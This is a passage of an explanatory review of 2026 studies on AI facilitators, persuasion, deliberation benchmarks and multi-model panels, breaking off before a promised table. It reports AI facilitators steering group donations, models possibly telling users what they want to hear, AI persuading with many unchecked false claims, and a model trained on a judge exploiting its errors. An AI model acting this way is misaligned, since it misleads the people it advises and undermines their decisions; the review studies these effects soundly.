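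When general-purpose language models were given the same people's opinions and rated the same summaries, their ratings never correlated above 0.4 with the people's. The researchers therefore trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human ratings. It takes about 0.03 seconds to compare a summary with one opinion, while most general models take more than eight seconds. Comparing a summary with 3,000 opinions would take a minute and a half at the first speed and almost seven hours at the second.

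They then tried it on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings. GPT-5's prompt included five example ratings.

| Quality | GPT-5, original questions | DeliberationJudge, original questions | DeliberationJudge, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the rater's view | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Informative | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
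| Neutral | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Suitable for policymakers | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

On new questions, the trained judge did worse than GPT-5 had done on the original ones. The study doesn't report GPT-5's results on the new questions, so it is unclear which model would do better on them. Training a much larger model, GPT-4.1, on the same ratings did not solve the problem.

The scores on the original questions may also be too high. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers split the ratings at random into training and test sets. Almost every summary in the test set would therefore also have been in the training set, with other people's ratings. The judge could have learned which summaries people liked without learning what makes a summary good. But individual ratings are noisy, so even a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1. We can't estimate from the study how close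 it could get, because no two people rated the same summary on behalf of the same opinion.

This matters for the study's ranking of 18 models, which relies on DeliberationJudge. GPT-5 mini came first with 0.622 out of 1, and the weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.550. The margins of error are about 0.004, but they don't include the judge's mistakes. For the five models whose summaries people had rated, the judge's overall ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking. A random ordering of five models would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The ranking suggests that very small models are worse, but it isn't reliable enough to choose between the top models.

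The judge also rated summaries as less representative of unusual opinions. The average gap was about 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random, and it appeared for every model. Some gap is expected because a short summary of 300 opinions can't give a rare view as much space as a common one. The judge may also be less accurate for opinions unlike those in its training data.

A cheap, reliable judge would let developers train facilitators automatically, but DeliberationJudge isn't reliable enough, and a model trained to score well with it could learn to exploit its mistakes. The Habermas Machine's reward model is also an automated judge, but it only selects drafts, and the members vote on the results, so its mistakes do less harm. An automatic score that replaces those votes needs to be checked against people's judgments on each new subject. The study recruited 100 people to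 write opinions and another 100 to rate summaries for each of its two new questions, and a ministry would need to do something similar before relying on such a score for its own question.

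## Measuring how AI changes what people and groups decide

People can endorse a statement from the Habermas Machine without knowing whether it changed their decision. Steering is a shift in a decision caused by the AI system that is meant to be helping. To detect it, researchers have to compare people who had the system with similar people who did not. To judge whether the shift was an improvement, they also need a standard for what counts as a good change of mind. In 2026, one experiment made such a comparison with charity donations, and another proposed a standard.

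### Dividing a charity budget

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had groups of three strangers divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, members privately stated how they would split the money, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately stated a split again. These final splits determined the real donations, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the total.

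In the first study, 68 groups (204 people) had a different facilitator in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. All three models had the same short prompt to help the group move towards an exact split. In the second study, 225 groups (675 people) had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini, which followed different instructions in each. One version summarised what members had said. The other watched for six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and responded with a short question or comment. The researchers told both versions not to introduce their own ideas.

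The main outcome was how much closer the members' splits became during the discussion. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which compares the disagreement within a group with what chance would produce, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = (300α + 100) / 4

One group's opening splits of 60/20/20, 45/30/25 and 40/30/30 scored 75. Identical splits usually score 100, and agreement no better than chance scores 25.

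| Facilitator | Rise in consensus score | Messages from members | Words from facilitator | Inequality of turns | Felt heard (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study: none | 28.9 | 15.0 | 0 | 2.22 | 4.5 |
| Second study: summaries | 31.8 | 14.0 | 186 | 2.39 | 4.4 |
| Second study: six problems | 26.4 | 14.0 | 120 | 2.14 | 4.4 |
| First study: Claude 4.5 Haiku | 27.9 | 12.4 | 226 | 2.51 | 4.3 |
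| First study: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.2 | 10.3 | 539 | 1.75 | 4.1 |
| First study: GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 10.9 | 579 | 2.07 | 4.1 |

Neither version of the facilitator in the second study significantly affected consensus. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, but groups with the version that watched for problems gained less than groups without a facilitator. The standard errors are about two points, so the true benefit of the summaries could be from about −3 to 9 points.

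The task left little room for improvement, since at least half of the groups without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. Members had the same information and little reason to disagree, and the rules rewarded them for agreeing. A facilitator might do more where people know different things or have conflicting interests, as they usually do in politics.

The consensus score can also be low when members nearly agree, if they favour an equal split. If three members choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34, they differ by only one percentage point, but they score 0, the same as if each had given everything to a different charity. This happens because α measures their disagreement relative to the overall variation in the numbers they chose, which is just as small here. This probably didn't cause the null result, since the plain distance between members' splits also shrank by similar amounts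 with and without a facilitator. But a developer who trained a facilitator to raise this score would be teaching it to discourage equal splits.

### Preferring the facilitator and feeling included

At the end, participants said which round they had preferred, and Parisi and colleagues report a significant preference for having a facilitator. The size of that preference is less clear, because two of the three rounds had a facilitator, so people choosing at random would pick a round with one two-thirds of the time. Those who preferred the round without a facilitator were probably a large minority, since their explanations mentioned their group's easy agreement 239 times. In the first study, participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least, although its groups had the largest average rise in consensus.

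Many participants said they preferred a facilitator because it included everyone. People who preferred the summaries gave this reason 90 times, and those who preferred the other version gave it 106 times. One wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". But participation did not become more equal. The variance in the number of messages each member sent, which was the measure of inequality, hardly differed between the three conditions. Members also sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present. In the first study, Gemini wrote more than four-fifths of the words in its discussions.

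Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. The evidence for it is weaker than the name suggests, because it comes from comments in which some people, explaining their preference, credited the facilitator with including everyone. When participants rated each round immediately afterwards, as a whole they reported feeling no more heard with a facilitator than without one, and they were equally satisfied with the outcome.

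Counting messages has its own limits. Without a facilitator, members sent five messages each on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so participation was already fairly equal. The count also doesn't measure influence. A better test would track whose proposals the others discussed and whose ended up in the final split.

### Where the money moved

Facilitators appeared to change where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of a round's budget when the facilitator watched for problems, and 3.8 points less when it wrote summaries. Measuring agreement alone would not have revealed this, because a group can agree as fully on 30% as on 35%.

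The researchers had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two versions of the facilitator they could make 18 comparisons. The reported p-values, below 0.001, remain significant after correcting for that number of comparisons. But each charity appeared in only about 75 groups per condition, and members of a group usually ended with nearly the same split. If the test treated a group's three members as independent, it overstated the evidence, and in the worst case a p-value of 0.001 would become about 0.06. The steering result is therefore plausible, but it needs a replication in which the researchers name the charity in advance.

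If every group had counted equally, the two shifts would have reduced the Global Fund for Women's share of the $7,200 by only about $65. A similar shift in a city's budget would matter more, especially if every department used the same facilitator and it always shifted spending in the same direction.

The transcripts suggest that a facilitator can steer a group without being told to, by choosing which proposal to repeat. Repetition makes a proposal easier to accept. In one discussion, a member proposed a 40/40/20 split between two animal charities and one that houses orphans, and another mentioned 50/50/0. Gemini repeated the more extreme split in five messages and asked each member to confirm it, and the group gave the orphans' charity nothing. The group might have chosen that split anyway, since all three members preferred the animal charities.

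GPT-5 mini went further in another group. It opened with three ready-made splits, and one member simply replied "option b". Later a member called Swan wrote "40-40-20" and added that the rainforest charity should get the 20, but GPT-5 mini gave the rainforest 40 when it calculated the group's average. Its final proposal was 21% for the rainforest, 34% for children and 45% for aid to Sudan, when the correct figures from the same inputs were 14%, 34% and 52%. A clerical error like this also steers the group, and members with five minutes to decide may not check the arithmetic.

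Parisi and colleagues did not test human facilitators, who might have steered the same discussions as much as the AI did, or more. They argue that an unassisted group is the realistic comparison because nobody hires a facilitator for a five-minute meeting. That is fair for short meetings, but a citizens' assembly would normally have a human facilitator.

The experiment also can't show whether giving less to the Global Fund for Women was a mistake. Any facilitator that has an effect will sometimes change the decision, and a group that changes its mind after hearing a neglected argument may have made a better decision.

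### The Deliberative Poll as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging AI influence by comparing it with the Deliberative Poll, a process that many people already consider a good way to change minds. (Kaushal and Singh (2025) use the same name for an unrelated benchmark, in which models deliberate with one another.) The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random, representative sample of citizens for their opinions on a set of proposals. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, before answering the same questions again. The change in their average answer is meant to show how the public's opinion would change if everyone had the time and information to think the issue through.

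The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Twenty-nine of the 65 proposals concern taxes, benefits, energy and voting, such as whether to pay every adult $1,000 a month. The rest concern how chatbots should behave, such as whether they may use a person's past conversations without telling them.

In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout, and the researchers did not tell them to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the topic of the proposals, and the others discussed travel as a control. Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said the chatbot had changed their views.

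For each proposal, the comparison uses the average change of opinion in the original poll and the average change after talking to a model. The researchers test whether proposals that gained support in the poll also tended to gain support in the chats. A made-up example with four proposals shows what this test can and can't detect.

| Proposal | Change in the poll | Change with model A | Change with model B |
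|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

The opinion shifts produced by both models correlate perfectly with those in the poll. Model A moves people in the same direction as the poll on every proposal, but half as far. Model B makes people more favourable to every proposal, including the one that poll participants turned against. Adding the same shift to every proposal doesn't change the correlation, so researchers should also report how often the model and the poll move opinion in the same direction.

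### How close the match was

The association was significant for the proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues show its size only in charts. If each proposal counts as an independent observation, the p-values imply a correlation of about 0.4 in both sets, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. At that correlation, the poll results would account for only about a sixth of the variation in how the chats moved opinion.

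This estimate could be too high or too low. Random error in the polls and the chats weakens the measured correlation, so the true one is probably higher. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the proposals aren't fully independent. The 65 proposals cover only 12 topics, and three of them, for example, ask about ranked-choice voting in local, state and congressional elections.

People in the control group, who discussed travel, showed no significant association with the polls. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that talking about the topic caused the match. This is probably right, but the control group was only a third as large as the other group, so the same association would have been harder to detect. Testing whether the two groups' correlations differ would be more convincing.

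The six models had similar effects on opinion. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a comparison on one topic could reliably detect a difference between two models only if it were at least about 0.9 points, which is roughly how much the average person's answers changed in total on the political questions. The results rule out very large differences between models, but a smaller bias in one of them could easily have gone unnoticed.

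Participants found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities, although both models changed opinions about equally. As in the charity experiment, people's views of the AI system were a poor predictor of its effect on them.

The association held within groups defined by political party and by people's initial opinions. But the polls brought people's opinions closer together, while the chats did not. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and grew by 0.03 after the chats, which was not significantly different from zero. In the polls on American politics, the overall spread of opinions fell by 0.13. In the chats on the same questions it rose by 0.11, though this was not significantly different from the control group's rise.

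Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that the poll participants met people who disagreed with them and the chatbot users didn't. The main score doesn't show whether the parties moved closer together. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal 8 and Republicans rate it 4, with equal numbers of each. The average rises by 0.5 if Republicans move to 5, which narrows the gap, but it rises by the same amount if both parties move up by half a point, which leaves the gap unchanged.

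Averages also hide changes in how participants rank relative to one another. Suppose four people's support for a proposal starts at 2, 4, 6 and 8. They might all move up by one point, or they might end at 9, 4, 5 and 6. The average rises by one point either way, but in the second case the strongest opponent has become the strongest supporter. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place in the order and 0 if as many pairs of people switch order as keep it. It would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A fuller version of DeliberationBench could also compare this measure.

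### Would other citizens have moved the same way?

The standard depends on the polls being repeatable. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay on the benchmark, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that they must assume people in another random sample would not have changed their minds in dramatically different ways.

Chance in selecting individuals adds fairly little error. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, a poll of 523 people measures the average change to within about 0.17 points. But participants influence each other in their small groups, so the poll contains fewer independent opinions than people. A new poll might also use different briefing materials and experts, and adding participants would not remove the effect of those choices.

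The best test would be to run the same poll twice with separate samples and calculate how strongly the two sets of changes correlate. This would also show how high a score a model could reasonably get. A model's score of 0.4 would be nearly as good as another group of citizens if the two polls correlated at 0.5, but poor if they correlated at 0.9. Researchers could get a rough answer from existing data by randomly dividing one poll's discussion groups into two halves. Both halves would have the same materials and experts, so they would probably match better than two separate polls.

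Public opinion and the facts also change. The questions on taxes and benefits come from 2019, and those on chatbots from 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll, and expect to need new data soon for many of the questions they kept.

### Is it good to agree with the poll?

Using a process as the standard means evaluators don't have to decide which policies are right. People who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that balanced information and discussion are a fair way to form an opinion on it. Earlier research found that participants in Deliberative Polls learn about the issues, which is some evidence that their opinions change for good reasons.

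But a model can reproduce a poll's result without giving people the reasons that moved the poll's participants. Suppose participants in an energy poll became more supportive of wind power after studying its costs. A model that favors wind power only because of its training data could cause the same shift with one-sided arguments and score well. A model with information about a cheaper technology invented since the poll might move people the other way and score badly. Hewitt and colleagues raise this second case and recommend investigating large differences individually. They also acknowledge that someone has to select the briefing materials and that the idea of deliberation behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy.

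Kroner Dale and colleagues' general reply is that the benchmark is a warning signal and should not become a training target. They are concerned by a correlation of zero, and especially by a negative one, but don't claim that a correlation of 1 would be ideal. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and presents different views fairly.

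Using the overall correlation as a warning signal is sensible and answers much of the criticism, since a warning signal can be useful without defining good influence. But it would detect only broad problems. A model that pushed people towards its developer's interests on three of the 36 proposals, perhaps those on collecting personal data, could still have a satisfactory overall correlation. Hewitt and colleagues consider such differences especially worrying, so the results for individual proposals may be more useful than the overall correlation.

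The researchers also plan to test each new model on simulated users and to recruit people only when the simulation gives an unusual result, which would make the benchmark much cheaper. However, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* found that simulated people can give realistic answers and still respond unrealistically to an attempt to influence them. A simulation with that weakness could miss the models that most need testing on people.

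### Persuasive skill in an adviser

The models in DeliberationBench acted as discussion partners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models persuade when told to. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems competed by text against members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters on a 100-point scale, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. When the aim was to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

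The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's feeling that the other side had made things up.

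An AI adviser has to be somewhat persuasive, because a correct warning is useless if nobody believes it. But if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, as these results suggest, how convincing an official finds the advice is a poor guide to whether it is right. Asking officials whether the tool was helpful would not solve this, because participants said they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as often as from accurate ones.

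Knowledge of the subject gives only a little protection. The AI's advantage over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The participants were volunteers in online surveys with little at stake, so an experienced official might do better given time to check the claims, but might not if they had to decide within the hour.

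The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect after about four and a half months. This fading matters less when AI advises decision-makers than when it is used in a political campaign, because a minister may sign an order straight after the conversation, and changing her mind later won't undo it.

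Limiting the length of the tool's answers would probably make it less persuasive, but participants also felt they learned less from the restricted AI. A ministry could instead test whether its officials can resist bad advice by having the tool argue for the better option in some cases and the worse one in others, without the officials knowing which. If they accepted 80% of the good recommendations and 75% of the bad ones, the tool would be changing their decisions mainly by being persuasive.

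## Models deliberating with one another

Some advisory tools have several AI models discuss a question, and an official who struggles to tell good advice from bad may find it reassuring when the models agree. Each model first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own. After two or three rounds, the program takes a vote or has another model write the final answer. The models may be copies of one model or come from different companies. The Metaculus bot teams, by contrast, only combined separate forecasts.

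### What to compare a panel with

Discussion is expensive. Five models that discuss a question for three rounds write 15 answers, and in the last two rounds each also has to read four others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers one could get for the same number of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for:

n = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of models, T is the number of rounds, and r is the answer's share of the tokens when a model answers alone. If r is a quarter, the discussion uses as many tokens as 25 independent answers. Comparing it with one quick answer would therefore mostly show the benefit of using 25 times as many tokens. Fairer baselines that use the same number of tokens are a vote among many independent answers, a single model that works for longer, or a judge that picks the best of several drafts.

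Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons a panel had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of these its lead disappeared when the alternative could also draw on several answers. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may be unrepresentative. One of them, by Choi and colleagues (2025), shows how a panel can look better than it is. Single answers were right 67.0% of the time and the panel 71.5%. But a vote among the panel's own first-round answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the panel would have done better to vote on those answers immediately.

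*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found much the same with 23 models. Discussion beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three of four sets of questions, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. How well discussion does depends on the alternative it is compared with. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model that took one longer attempt at hard maths problems got 43.5% right, compared with 58.8% for discussion. Revising answers for three rounds without seeing anyone else's got 61.0% right and used less than a third of the discussion's tokens.

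### Kaushal and Singh's test

Kaushal and Singh's DeliberationBench compares three deliberation protocols with a baseline of picking the best answer from a pool. They used 270 questions on facts, reasoning and specialist knowledge, and ran the whole experiment three times with different random seeds. Five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each drafted an answer. In the baseline, the stronger GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked one. In the first protocol, GPT-4o mini ranked the drafts, and in the second, it scored them on several criteria. In the third, a defender for each draft made an opening statement, a rebuttal and a closing argument, and then GPT-4o picked the winner.

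| Method | Win rate (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o picks a draft | 82.5 | 6,400 |
| GPT-4o mini ranks the drafts | 3.2 | 6,323 |
| GPT-4o mini scores the drafts | 0.6 | 8,346 |
| Defenders debate, then GPT-4o picks | 13.8 | 15,884 |

The baseline also won by a wide margin on hard questions and on those where the drafts disagreed most. Kaushal and Singh conclude that deliberation performs far worse than simple selection and usually costs more.

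Their evidence is weaker than it looks because the win rates measure preference, not accuracy. GPT-4o both picked the baseline's answer and judged it against the competing answers. If GPT-4o favors long answers, it will pick the longest draft and then declare it the winner, whether or not it is correct. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 68% of the verdicts, but it may have similar biases. The questions came with reference answers, so the researchers could have counted correct answers instead. It is also unclear what the win rates mean, because the paper describes separate contests between each protocol and the baseline, but the four rates add up to 100%, as they would in a single four-way contest.

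Only the third protocol, debate, involves discussion. The first is almost the same as the baseline except that a weaker model chooses, so its low score probably reflects the two models' different choices. The debate result is more interesting because GPT-4o made the final choice there too, but later usually preferred the answer it had picked without a debate. The arguments may have led it to a worse draft, or to a better one that it later misjudged. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and its models were already old by 2026.

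### Tracing what a discussion loses

Many questions that officials ask have no reference answer. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether models keep the relevant facts as they discuss a question. Its framework, DelibTrace, uses 710 personal dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 breaks the background into short factual statements, about 12 for a dilemma and 16 for a news story, and marks as critical those that could change the answer. Each model on a panel receives some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no, and writes a post that includes all of its facts. Over three rounds, the models read one another's posts and rewrite their own, with instructions to keep as many of their facts as possible.

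After each round, GPT-5 records which facts and which position each post contains. The main score is the share of critical facts that appear in at least one member's latest post. To measure diversity of opinion, the researchers use entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of members holding each position. With logarithms to base 2, a panel of six that splits three to three scores 1, a five-to-one split scores 0.65, and a unanimous panel scores 0.

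In one dilemma, the writer had booked a $1,000 holiday abroad with a boyfriend whose passport had expired in May 2018. After several reminders and some arguments, the writer planned to say nothing more and travel alone if he didn't renew it. One model on the panel first said the writer was wrong, and mentioned the expiry date, the reminders and how long the couple had been together. By the third round it had moved close to the majority's view that the writer had done nothing wrong, and its post no longer mentioned a passport. The share of facts still mentioned by any panel member fell from 100% to 40%.

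The table gives the percentage of critical facts left after three rounds when every member could read every other.

| Panel | Dilemmas | News |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 32.2 |
| Copies of Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 64.8 |
| Copies of Qwen 3.5 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| All three models | – | 59.8 |

Rewriting alone explains only part of the loss. When copies of GPT-4.1 revised their posts about the news without reading anyone else's, their coverage of critical facts fell by 19 points, compared with 68 in the discussion. GPT-4.1 may do worst because it writes briefly. Its descriptions of news articles averaged 87 words, while Gemini's averaged 146.

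The mixed panel did only slightly better than its members' separate results would predict, since the three single-model panels in the table average 56.2%. Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing models slows the loss of facts, because the mixed panel kept more facts than a panel of three GPT versions (35.7%). But most of that advantage probably came from including Gemini and Qwen, which keep more facts anyway.

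DelibTrace's separate score for individual members is misleading because it treats newly learned facts as if they were lost. The member in the passport example started with six facts and ended with two of them, plus one learned from the others. DelibTrace divides the two kept facts by all seven that the member held at the start or the end, which gives 29%. A member that kept all six and learned six more would score only 50%. The panel-wide score doesn't have this problem.

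A missing fact isn't always a failure. People who have discussed a passport for three rounds don't keep repeating when it expired. Omissions matter more here because the prompt for each new round contains only the question and the previous round's posts, so a fact that everyone omits is lost to later rounds. Showing every member the full list of facts in each round might prevent much of this loss. The researchers suggest a shared record of evidence but haven't tested one.

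Positions also converged. In 59% to 76% of cases, the majority's final position matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, so a panel may end up with the answer its model would have given without discussion. Telling members to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but hardly changed how many facts survived, so a panel that still disagrees hasn't necessarily kept its evidence.

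The researchers also found much more diversity of opinion in real online discussions than on the panels. This comparison is weak because they had selected the Reddit dilemmas for human disagreement, and nobody had asked the commenters to revise their views over three rounds. It also covers only the positions people took, not the facts they lost. Human groups may lose facts too, and DelibTrace's design draws on 1980s research by Stasser and Titus into how groups neglect information that only some members have. Nobody has run DelibTrace with people, so it can't show whether models lose more facts than human groups do.

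The researchers tested whether the loss affects decisions by giving the panels clear-cut dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly from the full story. The panels got 19% of them wrong, though some of these errors may come from giving members partial information and assigned positions rather than from the discussion itself. In another test, they gave one member a false story based on a news article. These false stories appeared in 59% of the final answers, although GPT-4.1 identified all of them as false when it had the whole article.

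### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two people who have never met, because models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models had both got wrong. On one dataset, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

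Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with equally similar errors could never raise this above 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those (9.1%) they were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but even on the items where people mostly agreed, the nine models were worth only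 2.7 votes.

Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), at 0.53 and 0.34. Because of shared errors, that panel's 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still beat every individual judge.

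Those models answered separately. Agreement after a discussion is even weaker evidence, because the models may have adopted each other's answers. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, discuss exam questions, the copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of them, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers from the same model. A tool should therefore report how the models voted before they read each other's answers.

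### When discussion has helped

The clearest gains come from panels of different models. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. When all three had the same background information, the error of their median forecast fell by 4%. This is a gain of 2 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, more than the Pros' lead over the bots in spring 2026. Panels of three copies of one model did not improve. The p-value for the mixed panel's gain was 0.017, but this was one of four tests, and the gain would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

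Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, provide stronger evidence. Three small models from different companies exchanged short messages until they agreed. Their agreed answers were more accurate than the average of their first answers in all four tasks: counting discs in a jar, judging scientific papers, spotting sabotage by another AI system, and forecasting the 2026 football World Cup. The World Cup forecasts were about as accurate as market prices, although 44 events are too few to rule out that the market was moderately more accurate. Copies of one model again became no more accurate by deliberating in the two tasks where the researchers tested them.

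Neither study compared the panel with an alternative at the same cost. In three of the four tasks, the best small model, working alone, beat the panel. Google's model was best at counting discs and forecasting football but worst at judging papers and spotting sabotage, so nobody could have known in advance which model to use. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a new kind of question. A ministry with a few hundred scored answers to similar questions could instead find out which model does best on them.

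Combining different models may help because they are less likely to talk each other out of a correct answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of models judge debates about science and technology. On panels of identical models, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. On mixed panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often, though discussion didn't significantly improve accuracy. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models.

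Discussion could also help if members can check claims with an outside tool, such as by running code, or if each has information the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the second possibility by giving five copies of Llama 3.1 8B different parts of the evidence for a choice between four options. They chose correctly 18% of the time after discussion, which was better than voting without discussion but worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Every member mentioned all its private evidence in only 6% of cases. The same model chose correctly 92.5% of the time when it read all the evidence. A stronger model might share its evidence better, but a ministry that can give one model all its documents should try that before paying for a panel.

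## Whether people decide better with the tool

A single model or a panel is worth buying only if the ministry's officials make better decisions with it. More accurate forecasts don't guarantee better decisions, as the flood barrier example showed.

### The threshold for acting

A precaution that costs 10 and avoids a loss of 100 is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 10%, the same threshold as for those barriers. One adviser gives 2% when the right probability is 15%, and another gives 95% when it is 70%. The second error adds more to the expected Brier score (0.063, compared with 0.017 for the first), but only the first leads to a wrong decision. Officials who follow the first adviser skip the precaution and face an expected loss of 15 instead of paying 10, so they are 5 worse off on average.

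The Brier score is still useful, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains it as an average over many possible decisions. The adviser who gives 95% would mislead someone whose precaution costs 80, because the precaution looks worthwhile at 95% but isn't at 70%. If every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average harm from an error is proportional to the amount it adds to the Brier score. That average suits a public leaderboard, whose readers face many different decisions. A ministry usually has some idea of its own threshold, so Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range. With a range of 5% to 20%, the ranking of the two advisers reverses.

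| Forecast | Right probability | Added to Brier score | Average loss, all thresholds | Average loss, thresholds of 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 0.017 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.063 | 3.1 | 0 |

If a ministry knows its threshold exactly, it can use net benefit, a measure from medical research that weighs correct warnings against false alarms. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) proves that the model with the highest net benefit is always the one that does best on the part of the Brier score that concerns that threshold. Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no calls a model gets right, is a worse choice because it counts a missed flood and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. It was still the most common measure at two of the three machine-learning conferences that Flores and colleagues surveyed.

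Businesses have run into the same problem. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a field study of AI sales forecasts at a bakery retailer, where minimising forecast error did not necessarily give the best business results. A bakery that would rather have bread left over than run out should bake more than the most accurate sales forecast.

### Picking winners on a fixed budget

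Officials who can fund only five projects need a good ranking more than good probabilities. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested rankings of 30 American technology ventures that were raising money on Kickstarter. Language models read 500-word summaries of two ventures at a time and predicted which would raise more. Each model compared every pair in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and each venture's number of wins set its place in that model's ranking. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 ventures on camera, without any technology.

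Leakage is very unlikely because the ventures launched after the models' training data ended, the summaries left out names and the money raised so far, and the researchers registered all the forecasts before the campaigns closed. The last column of the table shows how much the forecaster's top five ventures raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised.

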